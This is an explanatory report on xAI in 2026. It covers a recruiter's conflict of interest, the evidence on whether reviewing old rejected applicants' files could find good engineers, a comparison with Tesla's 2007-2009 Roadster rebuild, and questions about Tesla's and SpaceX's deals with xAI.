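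Akis appears to have kept his position at Human Capital while working for xAI. The firm's team page lists him as co-founder and president, and VC Beast describes him as holding both jobs at once. This creates a potential conflict of interest, because his job at xAI is to recruit the best engineers, while at Human Capital he stands to gain when such engineers start companies the firm can back or join companies it has already invested in.

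Human Capital also recruits for the companies it invests in, at no charge. The Milken Institute's *Armaan Ali*, a profile of the firm's other co-founder, reports more than 1,000 hires a year for some companies. The candidate review makes the overlap more direct because Akis would need to see which engineers had applied to xAI and what interviewers thought of them. Many of those engineers would be just as useful to a company in Human Capital's portfolio. He might also find that a promising candidate now worked for one of those companies, and hiring that person for xAI would hurt his own firm.

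There is no public evidence that Akis has steered anyone away from xAI or passed on what he learned there. It is also not publicly known whether xAI pays him or he has agreed to keep the two jobs separate. Human Capital's best-known investments do not include xAI or SpaceX, but it could have a smaller or more recent stake in either.

Musk presumably knew about Human Capital when he brought Akis in, and may have wanted him mainly for the firm's contacts. But a rejected candidate who applied to xAI in 2024 had little reason to expect that the president of a venture capital firm would later review their file.

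## Can old interview records reveal people wrongly rejected?

Musk and Akis could probably find some good engineers in xAI's old files, because an employer that rejects most of its applicants will reject some who would have done well. Picking them out is harder because an interview record mostly preserves what xAI's engineers thought at the time. If they misjudged someone, a person reading their notes may make the same mistake. Musk also apologised to people who never got an interview, and their files probably hold little beyond their written applications.

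### Why selective employers reject good people

In hiring, a false negative is a rejected candidate who would have done the job well. Some false negatives result from a shortage of places rather than bad judgement. A company with 200 places and 500 excellent applicants has to reject at least 300 of them, even if its interviewers never make a mistake.

Many technology companies have far more applicants per place than that. Bending Spoons, an app developer, hired 0.04% of its 800,000 applicants in 2025, or about 320 people, according to Fortune (2026). Gecko Robotics, a Pittsburgh company, received more than 40,000 applications for 32 internships in 2024.

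xAI may have been less short of places, because a company growing that fast often has more jobs than people it considers good enough to fill them. If so, most of the good engineers it turned away had failed to convince an interviewer or a reader of CVs, and had not simply lost out to someone better. Musk's apology makes more sense for rejections of that kind.

Interviewers also have a reason to be too strict, because their colleagues will notice a bad hire but not a good engineer who was rejected and went to work somewhere else. Gayle Laakmann McDowell, a former Google engineer, told Business Insider that Google's process was partly random and "geared to be risk averse". Candidates there had five interviews and could still be hired after a mediocre performance in perhaps one of them. She said Google had previously rejected many of the developers it hired.

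A long series of tests makes this worse. Suppose an excellent engineer has an 85% chance of passing each of four interviews. If the results are independent, the engineer has only about a 52% chance of passing all four. xAI put candidates through four interviews after the first call, though it has not said whether one poor result was enough to reject someone.

### How well interviews predict performance

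Researchers judge a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores are useless for predicting performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

For more than twenty years, most people in the field took their figures from a summary that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated them and concluded that the true relationships were "considerably lower than previously thought". *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates side by side, and the table gives five of them. The last column gives the value that validity exceeds in about nine settings in ten.

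| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Value exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a common scale. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful. Structured interviews ranked first on the revised list, but even .42 leaves a lot of room for error. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates would be the better worker a little under two-thirds of the time. For unstructured interviews the figure is about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

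The validity of structured interviews also varies widely around the average, from .18 to .66 in the middle 80% of settings. Sackett and colleagues suspect that part of this variation comes from how carefully employers design their interviews, so a company can't assume that the average applies to its own.

It is hard to say how well xAI's process predicted job performance. Writing code and solving a systems problem in front of an interviewer are close to work samples, which predict performance fairly well. Musk's rule that an interviewer should believe a 20-minute conversation over the CV looks weaker if the conversation is free-form. Employers can also predict performance better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of .47 across every combination of five common methods. Those five included integrity and personality tests, which xAI did not advertise, but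 its whole process may still have been better than any one of its stages.

Some researchers think the revised estimates are too low. The dispute is about range restriction, which arises because researchers can measure job performance only among people who were hired. If a company hires only high scorers, its employees' scores will all be similar, and the correlation between score and performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. Earlier researchers adjusted their figures upwards to allow for this. Sackett and colleagues argue that these adjustments were far too large. About 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, whom the company had usually hired by some other method, so hiring had not narrowed the range of their scores very much.

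Oh, Le and Roth replied that range restriction can matter in studies of that kind too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only for unusual conditions, such as when a company hired a tenth of its applicants or fewer using a method very similar to the one under study. Their answer seems persuasive. The dispute also matters little for xAI's files, because the old figure for structured interviews, .51, would raise the chance of picking the better of two candidates only from about 64% to 67%.

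### Nobody sees how a rejected candidate would have done

xAI can compare its interviewers' notes with the later work of the people it hired. It can't do this for the people it rejected, because they never did the job. Economists call this the "selective labels" problem: the employer's own decision determines whose outcome it gets to see.

xAI therefore can't count its false negatives, however good its records are. It also has no examples to learn from. A reviewer who wanted to know what a wrongly rejected candidate's file looks like would need a pile of files known to belong to such people, and no employer has one.

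The same problem makes it easy to misread an employer's studies of its own hiring. Laszlo Bock, who ran Google's personnel department, told The New York Times in *In Head-Hunting, Big Data May Not Be Such a Big Deal* that the relationship between interview ratings and later performance was "a complete random mess". He also said that university grades predicted nothing, except slightly for recent graduates. According to the recruitment site Zippia, Google had analysed tens of thousands of job interviews and found only one employee who was clearly good at hiring.

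Bock's remark applies only to people Google had hired, because Google couldn't compare ratings with performance for anyone else. Nearly all of those people must have interviewed well. The interviews could have kept out thousands of people who would have failed, even if ratings didn't predict performance among those hired. The remark therefore doesn't prove that Google might as well have hired at random.

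If small differences in rating meant little among the people Google hired, as Bock's finding suggests, they probably meant little just below the cut-off as well. So the best place for xAI to look for candidates it wrongly rejected is probably among those who narrowly missed the cut-off.

### A worked example

In this invented example, 10,000 people apply to a company, and 500 of them would excel there. The company interviews 1,200 people and makes 200 offers, 120 of them to people who would excel. Another 150 people who would excel are among the 1,000 it interviews and rejects, and the remaining 230 are among the 8,800 it never interviews.

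The company has missed 380 excellent people. It had only 200 offers to make, so it was bound to miss 300 of them. Perfect judgement would have gained it only the other 80.

A second reviewer then goes through the rejected files, finds half of the people who would excel, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Interviewed and rejected | Never interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 8,800 |
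| People who would excel | 150 (15%) | 230 (2.6%) |
| Excellent people flagged | 75 | 115 |
| Others flagged by mistake | about 43 | about 429 |
| Share of flagged people who would excel | 64% | 21% |

The reviewer is equally skilled with both groups. The results differ because excellent people are much rarer among those who never got an interview, so even with a low error rate, the reviewer will pick many people who aren't excellent.

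A success rate of 64% would be remarkable, since only 60% of the company's original offers went to people who would excel, but it probably rests on too generous an assumption about the second reviewer. The first interviewers recognised 120 of the 270 excellent people they met, or 44%, and made offers to about 9% of the others. The second reviewer is assumed to do better on both measures, which is unlikely for someone working mainly from the interviewers' own notes.

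If the reviewer instead repeats most of the first interviewers' errors and finds only a tenth of the excellent people in the interviewed group, the reviewer flags 15 of them, along with the same 43 or so others. The share of flagged people who are excellent then falls from 64% to 26%. Drawing names from the group at random would yield a share of 15%.

A second look therefore helps mainly when the reviewer knows something the first reviewer didn't. For an engineer who applied to xAI in 2024, that could be two years of later work, such as published code, a research paper, or a senior job at a competitor, none of which would be in the interview history. Musk and Akis could use the history to list candidates, but they would have to look elsewhere to learn whether xAI had been wrong to reject them.

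The 21% for people who never got an interview is too low to justify job offers, but xAI's first step with an applicant was only a 15-minute phone call. Calling all 544 or so people on the list would take about 136 hours and would reach 115 excellent engineers, more than the 75 in the other group. To get this result, though, the reviewer would have to find half of the excellent people using almost nothing but their CVs.

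### Judging engineers by their CVs

Aline Lerner, who founded the interview practice service interviewing.io, has tested how well recruiters judge engineers from their CVs. *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, by Lerner and Bergman, describes an experiment in which recruiters read CVs and decided whom they would interview. According to Clennett (2024), in *Recruiters remain terrible at assessing skills from reading a resume*, the recruiters made nearly 2,200 judgements about more than 1,000 CVs and recommended an interview for 62% of the candidates. Lerner and Bergman compared the judgements with the engineers' results in practice interviews and found that the recruiters did only slightly better than a coin toss.

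If a reviewer of xAI's files did no better than chance, the candidates they flagged among those never interviewed would be no better than that group as a whole. In the invented example, 2.6% of the flagged candidates would excel.

In an older experiment, described in *Resumes suck. Here's the data*, Lerner asked people to tell strong engineers from weaker ones by their CVs. She already knew most of the engineers' interview results. The judges barely agreed with one another. Their kappa was 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is the weaker of the two experiments because Lerner decided for herself who counted as strong, but her opinion can't explain why the judges disagreed.

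xAI had engineers read its applications, and engineers may be better at this than recruiters. Lerner says that hiring managers did about as badly in her studies. But both experiments used ordinary CVs, while xAI also asked for a statement of exceptional work, which should give a technical reader more to go on. Time matters too. The median recruiter in Lerner and Bergman's experiment spent 31 seconds on a CV, and Musk and Akis could presumably take longer over a short list than xAI's engineers did over every application.

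Other AI employers have similar doubts about their first filter. Bloomberg's *Google’s AI team tells job seekers its HR filters are unreliable* (2026) describes a document in which a safety team at Google DeepMind encouraged applicants to fill in a special form as well as the normal application, because it wanted to avoid losing people to Google's automatic screening. Collecting extra information when people apply is easier than searching for them years later.

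### What happened when employers looked again

Google has done something very close to what Musk proposed. In 2010 it went back to borderline software engineering candidates whom it had rejected. According to Google's *Review resumes*, a guide for other employers, the candidates had gained a few more years of experience by then and Google's own needs had changed. SHRM, a professional body for personnel managers, reports in *Using Algorithms to Build a Better Workforce* that a team that Bock assembled developed an algorithm for reviewing rejected applications, and that it helped Google hire engineers whom its normal screening had missed. The article and the guide probably describe the same programme.

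Google's guide doesn't give the number of applications it reopened or the number of people it hired, so it is poor evidence of how well the method works. The design is still informative, because Google looked only at near misses and waited until there was something new to learn about them. Google's explanation also leaves open whether the original rejections were mistakes, since an engineer who was ready in 2010 may have been correctly rejected in 2007.

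*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) has the best numbers, although the company it studied was not reviewing old rejections. It covers 88,666 applications to a large American firm for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their CVs alone. About 90% of the people they chose to interview were not hired, which suggests that the recruiters were not very good at choosing whom to interview.

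Li and colleagues built two computer models to choose applicants for interview. The first chose those with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second also favored applicants whose chances were harder to estimate, because the firm would learn more from interviewing them. The researchers estimated that the firm would have hired 32% of the first model's picks and 27% of the second's, compared with 10% of the recruiters' picks.

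The firm had never interviewed many of the people the models picked, so Li and colleagues inferred how they would have done from interviewed applicants with similar backgrounds. This works only if the recruiters weren't responding to something missing from the data. That assumption is reasonable here, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw largely the same information as the models.

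Another check used the firm's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. The few applicants whom strict recruiters let through did no better at interview than those whom lenient recruiters let through. If the strict recruiters had been good judges, the applicants they chose should have done better.

xAI could borrow this idea if its records show who made each decision. Candidates who met an unusually strict interviewer are more likely than others to have been rejected by bad luck, and a reviewer could start with them. This would add new information without anyone having to research the candidates, since no single interviewer could have known how strict the others were.

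*Hiring as Exploration* has limits as a guide to xAI. Li and colleagues used old records rather than running an experiment. More seriously, they measured whether the firm would have hired someone, which doesn't show whether that person would have been good at the job. If the firm's interviewers had poor judgement, a model trained on their decisions would learn to predict those poor decisions. The researchers had performance ratings for only a small number of employees, and they describe the evidence from these ratings as noisy, though it pointed in the same direction.

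The choice of model also changed which applicants were selected. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people recruiters interviewed. The first model would have cut this to 4.2%, while the second would have raised it to 24.3%. A search for people who resemble past hires will tend to pass over unusual candidates, even very good ones. This is a risk for xAI, which had hired heavily from a few large companies and whose reviewers might look for similar people.

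Ordinary recruiting software can add to the problem. When Google introduced a feature for finding past applicants in Hire, its recruiting product for other companies, the search results ranked people with positive feedback above those without it, and people who had declined an offer above those the employer had rejected. This is a sensible way to fill a job quickly, but it puts people whom interviewers wrongly rejected near the bottom of the list.

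Lerner's *For six years, we ran the largest blind eng hiring experiment* has the most direct evidence that companies reject engineers they would have hired after an interview. From 2016 to 2022, her company arranged about 10,000 real interviews in which the employer didn't see a CV or know who the candidate was. The interview was otherwise the employer's normal first technical test. Lerner reports that many of the people who got offers were already in the employer's records as applicants it had rejected based on their CVs. One company had rejected a man three times before it hired him.

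Lerner sells this service, and she gives no figure for "many". But her account is plausible, and it helps to explain why these employers changed their minds. Lerner sent them only engineers who had done well in practice interviews, and the employers then tested those engineers themselves rather than rereading their CVs. Both steps produced information that wasn't in the original file.

### Ethan He's case

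One person's history seems to support Musk's suspicion about xAI. Ethan He says the company rejected him in 2023 and hired him in 2025.

His case shows that xAI did not hold a rejection against people forever, but it is weak evidence that the first decision was wrong. By 2025 he had two more years of experience and xAI was much larger, with many more kinds of work, so both decisions could have been right at the time.

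Someone whom xAI rejected in 2023 and again in 2025 has much less reason than he does to mention it in public, so one success doesn't show how many rejected candidates would have succeeded. xAI also hired him the year before Musk announced the candidate review, so his case can't show whether searching old records works.

### How an outsider could judge xAI's review

To judge the candidate review, an outsider would need to know how many people xAI contacted, how many it hired and how many were still there a year or so later. Thirty hires would be impressive if xAI had contacted 100 people, but if it had contacted 5,000, the hiring rate would be 0.6%, the same as the share of all applicants hired by the firm that Li and colleagues studied. Separate figures for people who had interviewed before and people who had not would also help, because the second group should be much harder to choose from.

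Even a large number of hires from the rejected candidates would not prove that the original rejections were mistakes. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Dipping Into the Rejected Candidates Pile* raises the possibility that xAI had used up its first choices and was turning to its backups. A company that has lost many of its senior engineers might accept people it would rightly have turned down a year earlier. Retention and performance would be better evidence, especially if xAI compared these hires with others it made for similar jobs in the same months.

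Who replies could also skew the results. The engineers xAI was most wrong to reject have probably done well elsewhere since, and they have the least reason to come back. If the review produced only average hires, that could mean the files held few excellent people or the excellent ones said no. Knowing how many people declined to talk to xAI would help distinguish these explanations.

xAI could learn more by running a small experiment. Musk and Akis could choose 100 promising people from the old files, add another 100 rejected candidates picked at random, and have engineers interview all 200 without knowing which were which. If the chosen group did no better, the records would not be helping. Experiments in hiring can be far larger than this: Chicago Booth describes one in which researchers randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a person, an interview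 with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. For xAI, the main cost would be the time of its engineers, who would have to spend it interviewing people whom nobody had picked out as promising.

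## Did the same thing happen at Tesla?

Something similar happened at Tesla between 2007 and 2009. Musk wrote only "Same thing happened with Tesla" and gave no date, but his older accounts of those years describe a badly designed first car, a new set of managers and a redesign of nearly everything. The comparison fairly describes xAI's trouble, but it is much weaker evidence that xAI would recover, because Tesla's faults were easier to find and its chief technology officer stayed to fix them.

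CleanTechnica's *Total Mess at Elon Musk's xAI* reproduces Grok's reply to an X user who asked what Musk was talking about. The reply was about Tesla's early "design iterations, production pivots, and near-restarts". A chatbot's answer isn't evidence of what Musk meant, but Tesla's early history is the best place to look for it.

### An electric drivetrain in a Lotus body

The engineer Martin Eberhard and his business partner Marc Tarpenning founded Tesla in July 2003. Eberhard had been impressed by the tzero, a one-off electric sports car from AC Propulsion, a small Californian company. According to *Tesla's wild ride* (Copeland, 2008), he planned to license AC Propulsion's drivetrain, the parts that power the wheels, and pay an existing carmaker to build the car. The car, called the Roadster, would be based on the Lotus Elise, a $45,000 sports car.

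Musk invested $6.35 million of Tesla's first $6.5 million in 2004 and became chairman, with Eberhard as chief executive. Eberhard's business plan that year estimated that bringing the Roadster to market would cost $25 million. The Register's *Elon Musk hits out at co-founder's Tesla Roadster allegations* (2009) quotes a post in which Musk said the actual cost was more than $140 million.

Musk told Tesla's shareholders in 2016 that both halves of the plan rested on false premises, which "turned out to be staggeringly dumb". *Elon Musk Confessions* (Fehrenbacher, 2016) reports the reasons that Musk and J.B. Straubel, the chief technology officer, gave. AC Propulsion controlled its motor with analogue electronics, so Tesla's engineers had to rewrite all the code involved. Air cooling wasn't enough for its battery pack. The pack was also too big for the Elise, so Tesla had to stretch the car,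 and the changes invalidated the crash tests Lotus had already passed.

Musk said Tesla ended up using 6% to 7% of the original technology. He compared the work to buying a house and then changing everything except one wall in the basement. Tesla had once used a similar figure to show that the Roadster was a car in its own right. Engadget's *Tesla Motors says its Roadster is not a converted Lotus Elise* quotes Darryl Siry, Tesla's head of sales and marketing, putting the parts shared with the Elise at "under 7%".

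Not all of the redesign followed from bad premises. *Lotus Position* (Eberhard, 2006), a company blog post, lists a doorsill two inches lower than the Elise's, wider seats, electrically activated door latches, custom headlights and a carbon-fibre body. In it, Eberhard credited Musk with pushing him "not to be such a wimp" about the carbon fibre. Two years later, after losing his job, he told Copeland that such features would not have sold a single extra car and that each had added risk.

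Musk agreed that his changes cost money, but argued that nobody could sell a $100,000 car that "looks like crap". He also ridiculed the idea that a door latch could explain an overrun of more than $115 million. He was right about the latch, but lowering the doorsill was more serious because it lost Tesla much of the saving from using a chassis that had already passed its crash tests.

The two men disagreed most about the transmission. Eberhard told Autoblog (2008) that Musk had ordered a two-speed gearbox, which Eberhard thought was an unnecessary risk for the first cars. Musk said that he would have preferred one speed and a stronger motor, but that Eberhard didn't want to depart from AC Propulsion's motor. Eberhard answered that the transistors for a stronger motor were not on sale in 2004. Neither disputes that Musk refused to accept a slower car.

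Two suppliers then failed to make a working two-speed gearbox. In November 2007 Ricardo, an engineering firm, estimated that a reliable one would take another year. Tesla went back to a single speed with a stronger motor, and Musk said the result was better than the car he had promised. But production began before the new version was ready, and Tesla expected to replace the gearbox in the first 40 cars.

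### Eberhard's removal

In April 2007 Tesla told investors that a Roadster would cost about $65,000 to build. Two months later, one of those investors analysed the costs and found that the first 50 cars would cost well over $100,000 on average. When Tom Colson, the head of manufacturing, presented the analysis at a staff meeting, Eberhard told him, "If this is true, you and I are both fired."

In an email to customers, *The Importance of Options* (Musk, 2009), Musk wrote that the audit had put the cost of each car at close to $140,000. Tesla had promised most early cars for $92,000, so at that cost it would have lost about $48,000 on each. The cost fell substantially over the next two years.

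| Date | Cost of building a Roadster | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | $65,000 | Tesla, to investors |
| Summer 2007 | About $140,000 | An investor's audit, as Musk reported it |
| January 2009 | $90,000 to $100,000 | Musk, to customers |
| June 2009 | $80,000 | Musk, in a company blog post |

The figures are not perfectly comparable, because the January 2009 figure leaves out fixed costs and the June figure covers only materials. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla to turn a profit in July, CEO says* reports the June figure.

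The board removed Eberhard as chief executive in August 2007. Musk's public announcement, *A message from Elon Musk, Chairman of Tesla Motors, Inc* (2007), presented this as a succession that Eberhard and the board had been planning since early that year. But in Business Insider's *Tesla's Original CEO Reveals What It's Like To Get Fired*, Eberhard says that the board met without him and that Musk then phoned to tell him. "I didn't get to defend myself," he says. He worked out that the meeting had broken the company's bylaws, so the board had to meet again by conference call.

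These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Eberhard had joined a board committee to look for his own replacement and so expected to go at some point, though not that week. The accounts disagree more about who was to blame for the costs. Eberhard told Copeland that he had spent months asking to hire a finance chief and an operations chief, and that the board would not approve his choices. Laurie Yoler, a board member, said Eberhard could have hired anyone he liked but was holding out for Musk's approval.

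Michael Marks, a former head of the electronics manufacturer Flextronics, took over temporarily. He ranked about a dozen problems that could delay the car, with the battery pack, battery cooling and transmission at the top. He postponed the launch by at least six months, shelved plans for an Albuquerque factory to build Tesla's second model, and closed a side business that would have made battery packs in Thailand for other companies. Eberhard left Tesla altogether at the end of 2007, and over the next month the company dismissed a tenth of its staff. Colleagues considered most of those dismissed loyal to Eberhard, who called the cuts a "Stealth Bloodbath". An adviser to one of Tesla's investors told Copeland that the company simply had to spend less.

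### October 2008

Ze'ev Drori, the permanent chief executive who followed Marks, lasted less than a year. On 15 October 2008 Musk announced that he would take the post himself, cut staff and delay Tesla's next car, the Model S, as Copeland reported the same day in *Tesla's wild ride continues* (2008). The cuts affected up to 87 of 363 employees and contractors, or 24%, according to Los Angeles Times figures cited in The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Death Watch 29*.

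Musk explained himself in a company blog post titled "Extraordinary times require focus", which ProRhetoric, a publication for people who write for executives, quotes at length. He blamed the financial crisis but also wrote that he was "raising the performance bar". He added that almost all of those leaving would count as good performers at most companies, but that Tesla needed a "special forces philosophy". The dismissals after the audit of xAI in March 2026 were similar.

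In the passages ProRhetoric quotes, Musk never wrote that Tesla had been built wrongly. ProRhetoric criticized him for acknowledging the company's older problems "only in the most backhanded way". He was more open three months later in the email to customers, which described "a near complete change in the makeup of the senior management team" and the re-engineering of virtually the whole Roadster.

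Tesla came close to failing that winter. Late in 2008 it announced $40 million of new financing, which Musk called "significantly more than we need". In January he told a meeting of customers that the round had been "a really close call", according to Autoblog (2009). Tesla's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2010), filed before it sold shares to the public, supports his later account. Tesla lost $82.8 million in 2008 and ended the year with $9.3 million in cash, enough to cover less than six weeks of losses at that rate.

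By September 2009 Tesla had $106.5 million, and by the end of that year it had sold 937 Roadsters. It reported a gross profit of $7.75 million for the first nine months of 2009, but $7.65 million of its revenue came from selling emissions credits, which other carmakers buy to meet clean-air rules. Without the credits, it would have roughly broken even before research and overheads. That fits Musk's 2016 statement that the Roadster did not earn a positive margin until the end of 2009.

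### Which episode Musk probably meant

Musk's closest match to his words about xAI comes from June 2009, when Eberhard had just sued him. *Tesla's Founder Sues Tesla's CEO* (Squatriglia, 2009) reports that Eberhard accused Musk of orchestrating his removal and trying to "rewrite history". Musk replied on Tesla's website that "we essentially had to spend the development money twice". He wrote that after Eberhard stepped down, Tesla had to redesign, retool or find a new supplier for "almost every major system on the car". He listed the body, heating and air conditioning, motor, power electronics, transmission and battery pack (extracts in Autoblog, 2009).

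If Tesla paid for its development twice, it was not built right the first time. Musk was answering a lawsuit, so he had good reason to blame the period when Eberhard was in charge. But he gave much the same account of the engineering in 2016, when there was no lawsuit and he included himself among those who had been "completely clueless".

Two later episodes at Tesla are less similar to xAI's. In 2018 Tesla struggled to mass-produce the Model 3, its first cheaper car. *6 Things We Just Learned from Tesla's Shareholder Meeting* (Kelleher, 2018) describes a company that had repeatedly missed production goals and a chief executive at odds with Wall Street. According to CleanTechnica, Tesla had automated too much, came within two weeks of running out of money and recovered by building cars in a tent. This episode is a closer match in one respect, because Musk was already chief executive, as he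 was at xAI. But Tesla was fixing its production line and did not have to start over on the car or the company.

The other possibility is Tesla's driving software, which CleanTechnica reports the company has rewritten almost from scratch at least twice after deciding its approach was wrong. This is the closest of Tesla's rebuilds to xAI's work, since both depend on training AI systems. The comparison would also be discouraging, because CleanTechnica judged in March 2026 that Tesla was still nearly a decade behind on its plans for driverless taxis.

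### Where the comparison holds

At both companies, the first version of the main product fell short, Musk brought in outsiders to examine it, and many of the original leaders left. Tarpenning, Eberhard's old friend, told Copeland that the people who run a company of three "are not the same people" who run one of 300. Musk gave xAI's staff almost exactly the same explanation in February 2026.

The largest difference is Musk's own position. By his account, Tesla improved after it replaced the chief executive who had let costs get out of control. Musk had run xAI from the start, so he could replace only the people below him.

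If Eberhard's version is right, the two cases are more alike, because Musk helped to shape both of the companies that he later described as badly built. Musk had demanded the final say over decisions when he first invested, and Tarpenning remembered that staff always had to ask, "What will Elon think of that?" The doorsill, the body panels and the insistence on speed suggest that Eberhard is at least partly right, but they don't explain why Eberhard was still working from a cost of $65,000 in the spring of 2007.

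Tesla's example also implies a slow recovery for xAI. About two years passed after the audit of the Roadster's costs before Musk could report that the supply chain was healthy and the car cost less to build than it sold for. On the same timeline, a recovery starting in March 2026 would take until the spring of 2028, but Musk had promised that xAI would catch up by the end of 2026.

### Why xAI may be harder to rebuild

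A car's faults can be found and measured. Tesla knew that the Roadster cost $140,000, that its gearboxes wore out and that one body supplier could make at most three a week. Straubel took a car apart and went through every circuit board and bracket looking for savings. A coding benchmark can show that one AI model does worse than another, but not whether the cause is the training data, the training method, the model's size or something else. Testing each possibility may mean training another model.

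This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Tesla's managers could have added up the price of the Roadster's parts at any time, yet their estimate was still wrong by a factor of two a few months before production was due to start. Some of xAI's problems were fairly plain, including its late start on coding agents.

Staff are a bigger difficulty. Other carmakers were working on electric cars in 2008, but an engineer who wanted to build one had few places to go during the financial crisis. AI researchers in 2026 had many options, and those with large offers from other companies didn't have to stay through a rebuild. The Next Web reports that Meta offered some researchers packages worth up to $300 million over four years.

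Tesla also kept Straubel, the person who knew most about its technology. He had been there nearly from the beginning, led the work on the new motor, and was still chief technology officer in 2016. According to *'Tesla death watch'* (Boyer, 2024), a legal settlement in 2009 recognised five founders, including Musk and Straubel. Two of the others, Eberhard and Tarpenning, had left by the middle of 2008. Tesla therefore shows that a company can recover from losing important founders, but not that it can recover from losing all of them except Musk, as xAI had by the end of March.

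Tesla's customers were unusually patient too. They had paid deposits, some of nearly $100,000, for a car that was a year late, and only about 30 of almost 1,000 asked for refunds. But they could hardly buy anything like it elsewhere, while a programmer disappointed with Grok can switch to Claude Code the same day. One Electrek reader commented that Musk had succeeded in expensive industries where the mainstream had missed the opportunity, and that in AI he faces rich competitors who are already ahead.

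Electrek objects that Musk was "laser-focused on two companies" in 2008 and now has half a dozen. That is a reasonable worry, but even in early 2008 he was spending only two or three days a week at Tesla's headquarters.

Even if xAI's situation matched Tesla's exactly, Tesla would be only one case. People remember its rebuild because the company survived, partly because investors provided money at the last moment and the American government later lent it $465 million. Companies that redesigned everything and then ran out of money are less likely to be remembered. Musk's own record is mixed. Twitter lost about 80% of its staff within months of his buying it in 2022, and according to Electrek, its value fell by roughly 70% before xAI bought it. xAI was at least far safer financially than Tesla had been, because SpaceX owned it.

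### Hardware and research

The Next Web argues that Musk's management style works better for hardware than for research. It credits his large risks, extreme deadlines and quick design changes with producing remarkable rockets and cars, but says the same pressure drives out the most valuable researchers, who have plenty of alternatives and little patience for instability. The loss of all eleven co-founders fits this argument well, but several other things could also explain it, including the money they made from the sale to SpaceX.

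Building a large language model is largely an engineering problem. It takes enormous numbers of chips, a reliable power supply and software that keeps everything running for weeks. Musk's methods suit that work well, and xAI's Colossus computer, with more than 200,000 Nvidia chips, was one of the largest of its kind. Under Musk, xAI went from nothing to a model that ranked first on Chatbot Arena in under three years. Its weakness in coding may have come from its priorities, which a forceful chief executive can change faster than most.

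This answer is persuasive for catching up, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already shown that a good coding agent could be built and roughly what it should do. But Musk said he wanted to overtake them, and the answer is less persuasive for that because it would probably take new research ideas. xAI would have to persuade the people who had those ideas to stay.

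## What did the admission mean for investors?

Before Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right", Tesla had agreed in January 2026 to invest $2 billion in it, and SpaceX had bought the whole company in February, reportedly for $250 billion. Critics accused him of selling his own shareholders something broken. They have a good case that he had conflicts of interest, but his post adds little to it because it doesn't show what he knew when he made the deals. People who bought SpaceX shares in June have a separate and possibly stronger complaint about what SpaceX left out of its prospectus.

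### The deals and their dates

On 16 January Tesla agreed to buy preferred shares in xAI's latest funding round. Such shares usually rank ahead of ordinary shares if a company fails. Tesla told its own shareholders about the agreement on 28 January. Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026) quotes the disclosure, in which Tesla said the terms were consistent with those other investors had accepted. Press reports usually put xAI's value in that round at about $230 billion.

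SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares on 2 February. Its 3 June prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), confirms the date. The valuations are less official; Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributes them to people familiar with the deal and to a memo to staff.

Because of that purchase, Tesla received SpaceX shares. In May, Electrek (2026) reported, from an amendment to Tesla's annual report, that Tesla had completed its investment on 12 March, the day Musk published his post about xAI's foundations. Electrek had written in March that the admission came six weeks after Tesla put the money in, but six weeks was the time since the investment was disclosed. Tesla had agreed to invest eight weeks before the post.

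| Date in 2026 | Event | Sum | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Tesla agrees to invest in xAI | About $2 billion, at about $230 billion for xAI | Tesla's disclosure for the investment, press reports for xAI's value |
| 28 January | Tesla discloses the agreement | – | Tesla's shareholder update |
| 2 February | SpaceX buys xAI | $250 billion for xAI, $1.25 trillion combined | Prospectus for the date, press reports for the sums |
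| 12 March | Tesla completes the investment, and Musk publishes his post | – | Tesla's amended annual report, as Electrek described it |
| 31 March | Tesla values its SpaceX shares | $2.002 billion | Tesla's quarterly report |
| 12 June | SpaceX lists on the stock market | $75 billion raised | Press reports, which match the prospectus |

Tesla had an unrealized gain on its SpaceX stake by the time SpaceX listed. *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Tesla held 18.99 million SpaceX shares. Tesla (2026) valued the stake at $2.002 billion at the end of March, or about $105 a share. SpaceX expected to sell its shares to the public at $135, which would make the stake worth about $2.56 billion, 28% more than in March.

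That gain makes it hard to argue that the investment had cost Tesla money by June. But it is poor evidence that xAI was worth the price, because a SpaceX share also includes a stake in the company's rocket and satellite businesses.

### What the critics argued

Electrek made the fullest case against Musk, accusing him of self-dealing. It argued that he persuaded Tesla's board, which it said he "effectively controls", to put shareholders' money into xAI, his private company, and then had SpaceX buy xAI. Weeks later, he admitted that xAI needed rebuilding. Electrek asked whether Tesla's directors understood what they were buying and whether SpaceX's investors had full disclosure before the merger closed.

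Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI when they merged. SpaceX describes the two companies in its prospectus as "entities under common control", and Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts his share of SpaceX's votes at 85.1% before the listing. He was Tesla's chief executive but did not hold a majority of its votes, so his control there depended on his influence over the board.

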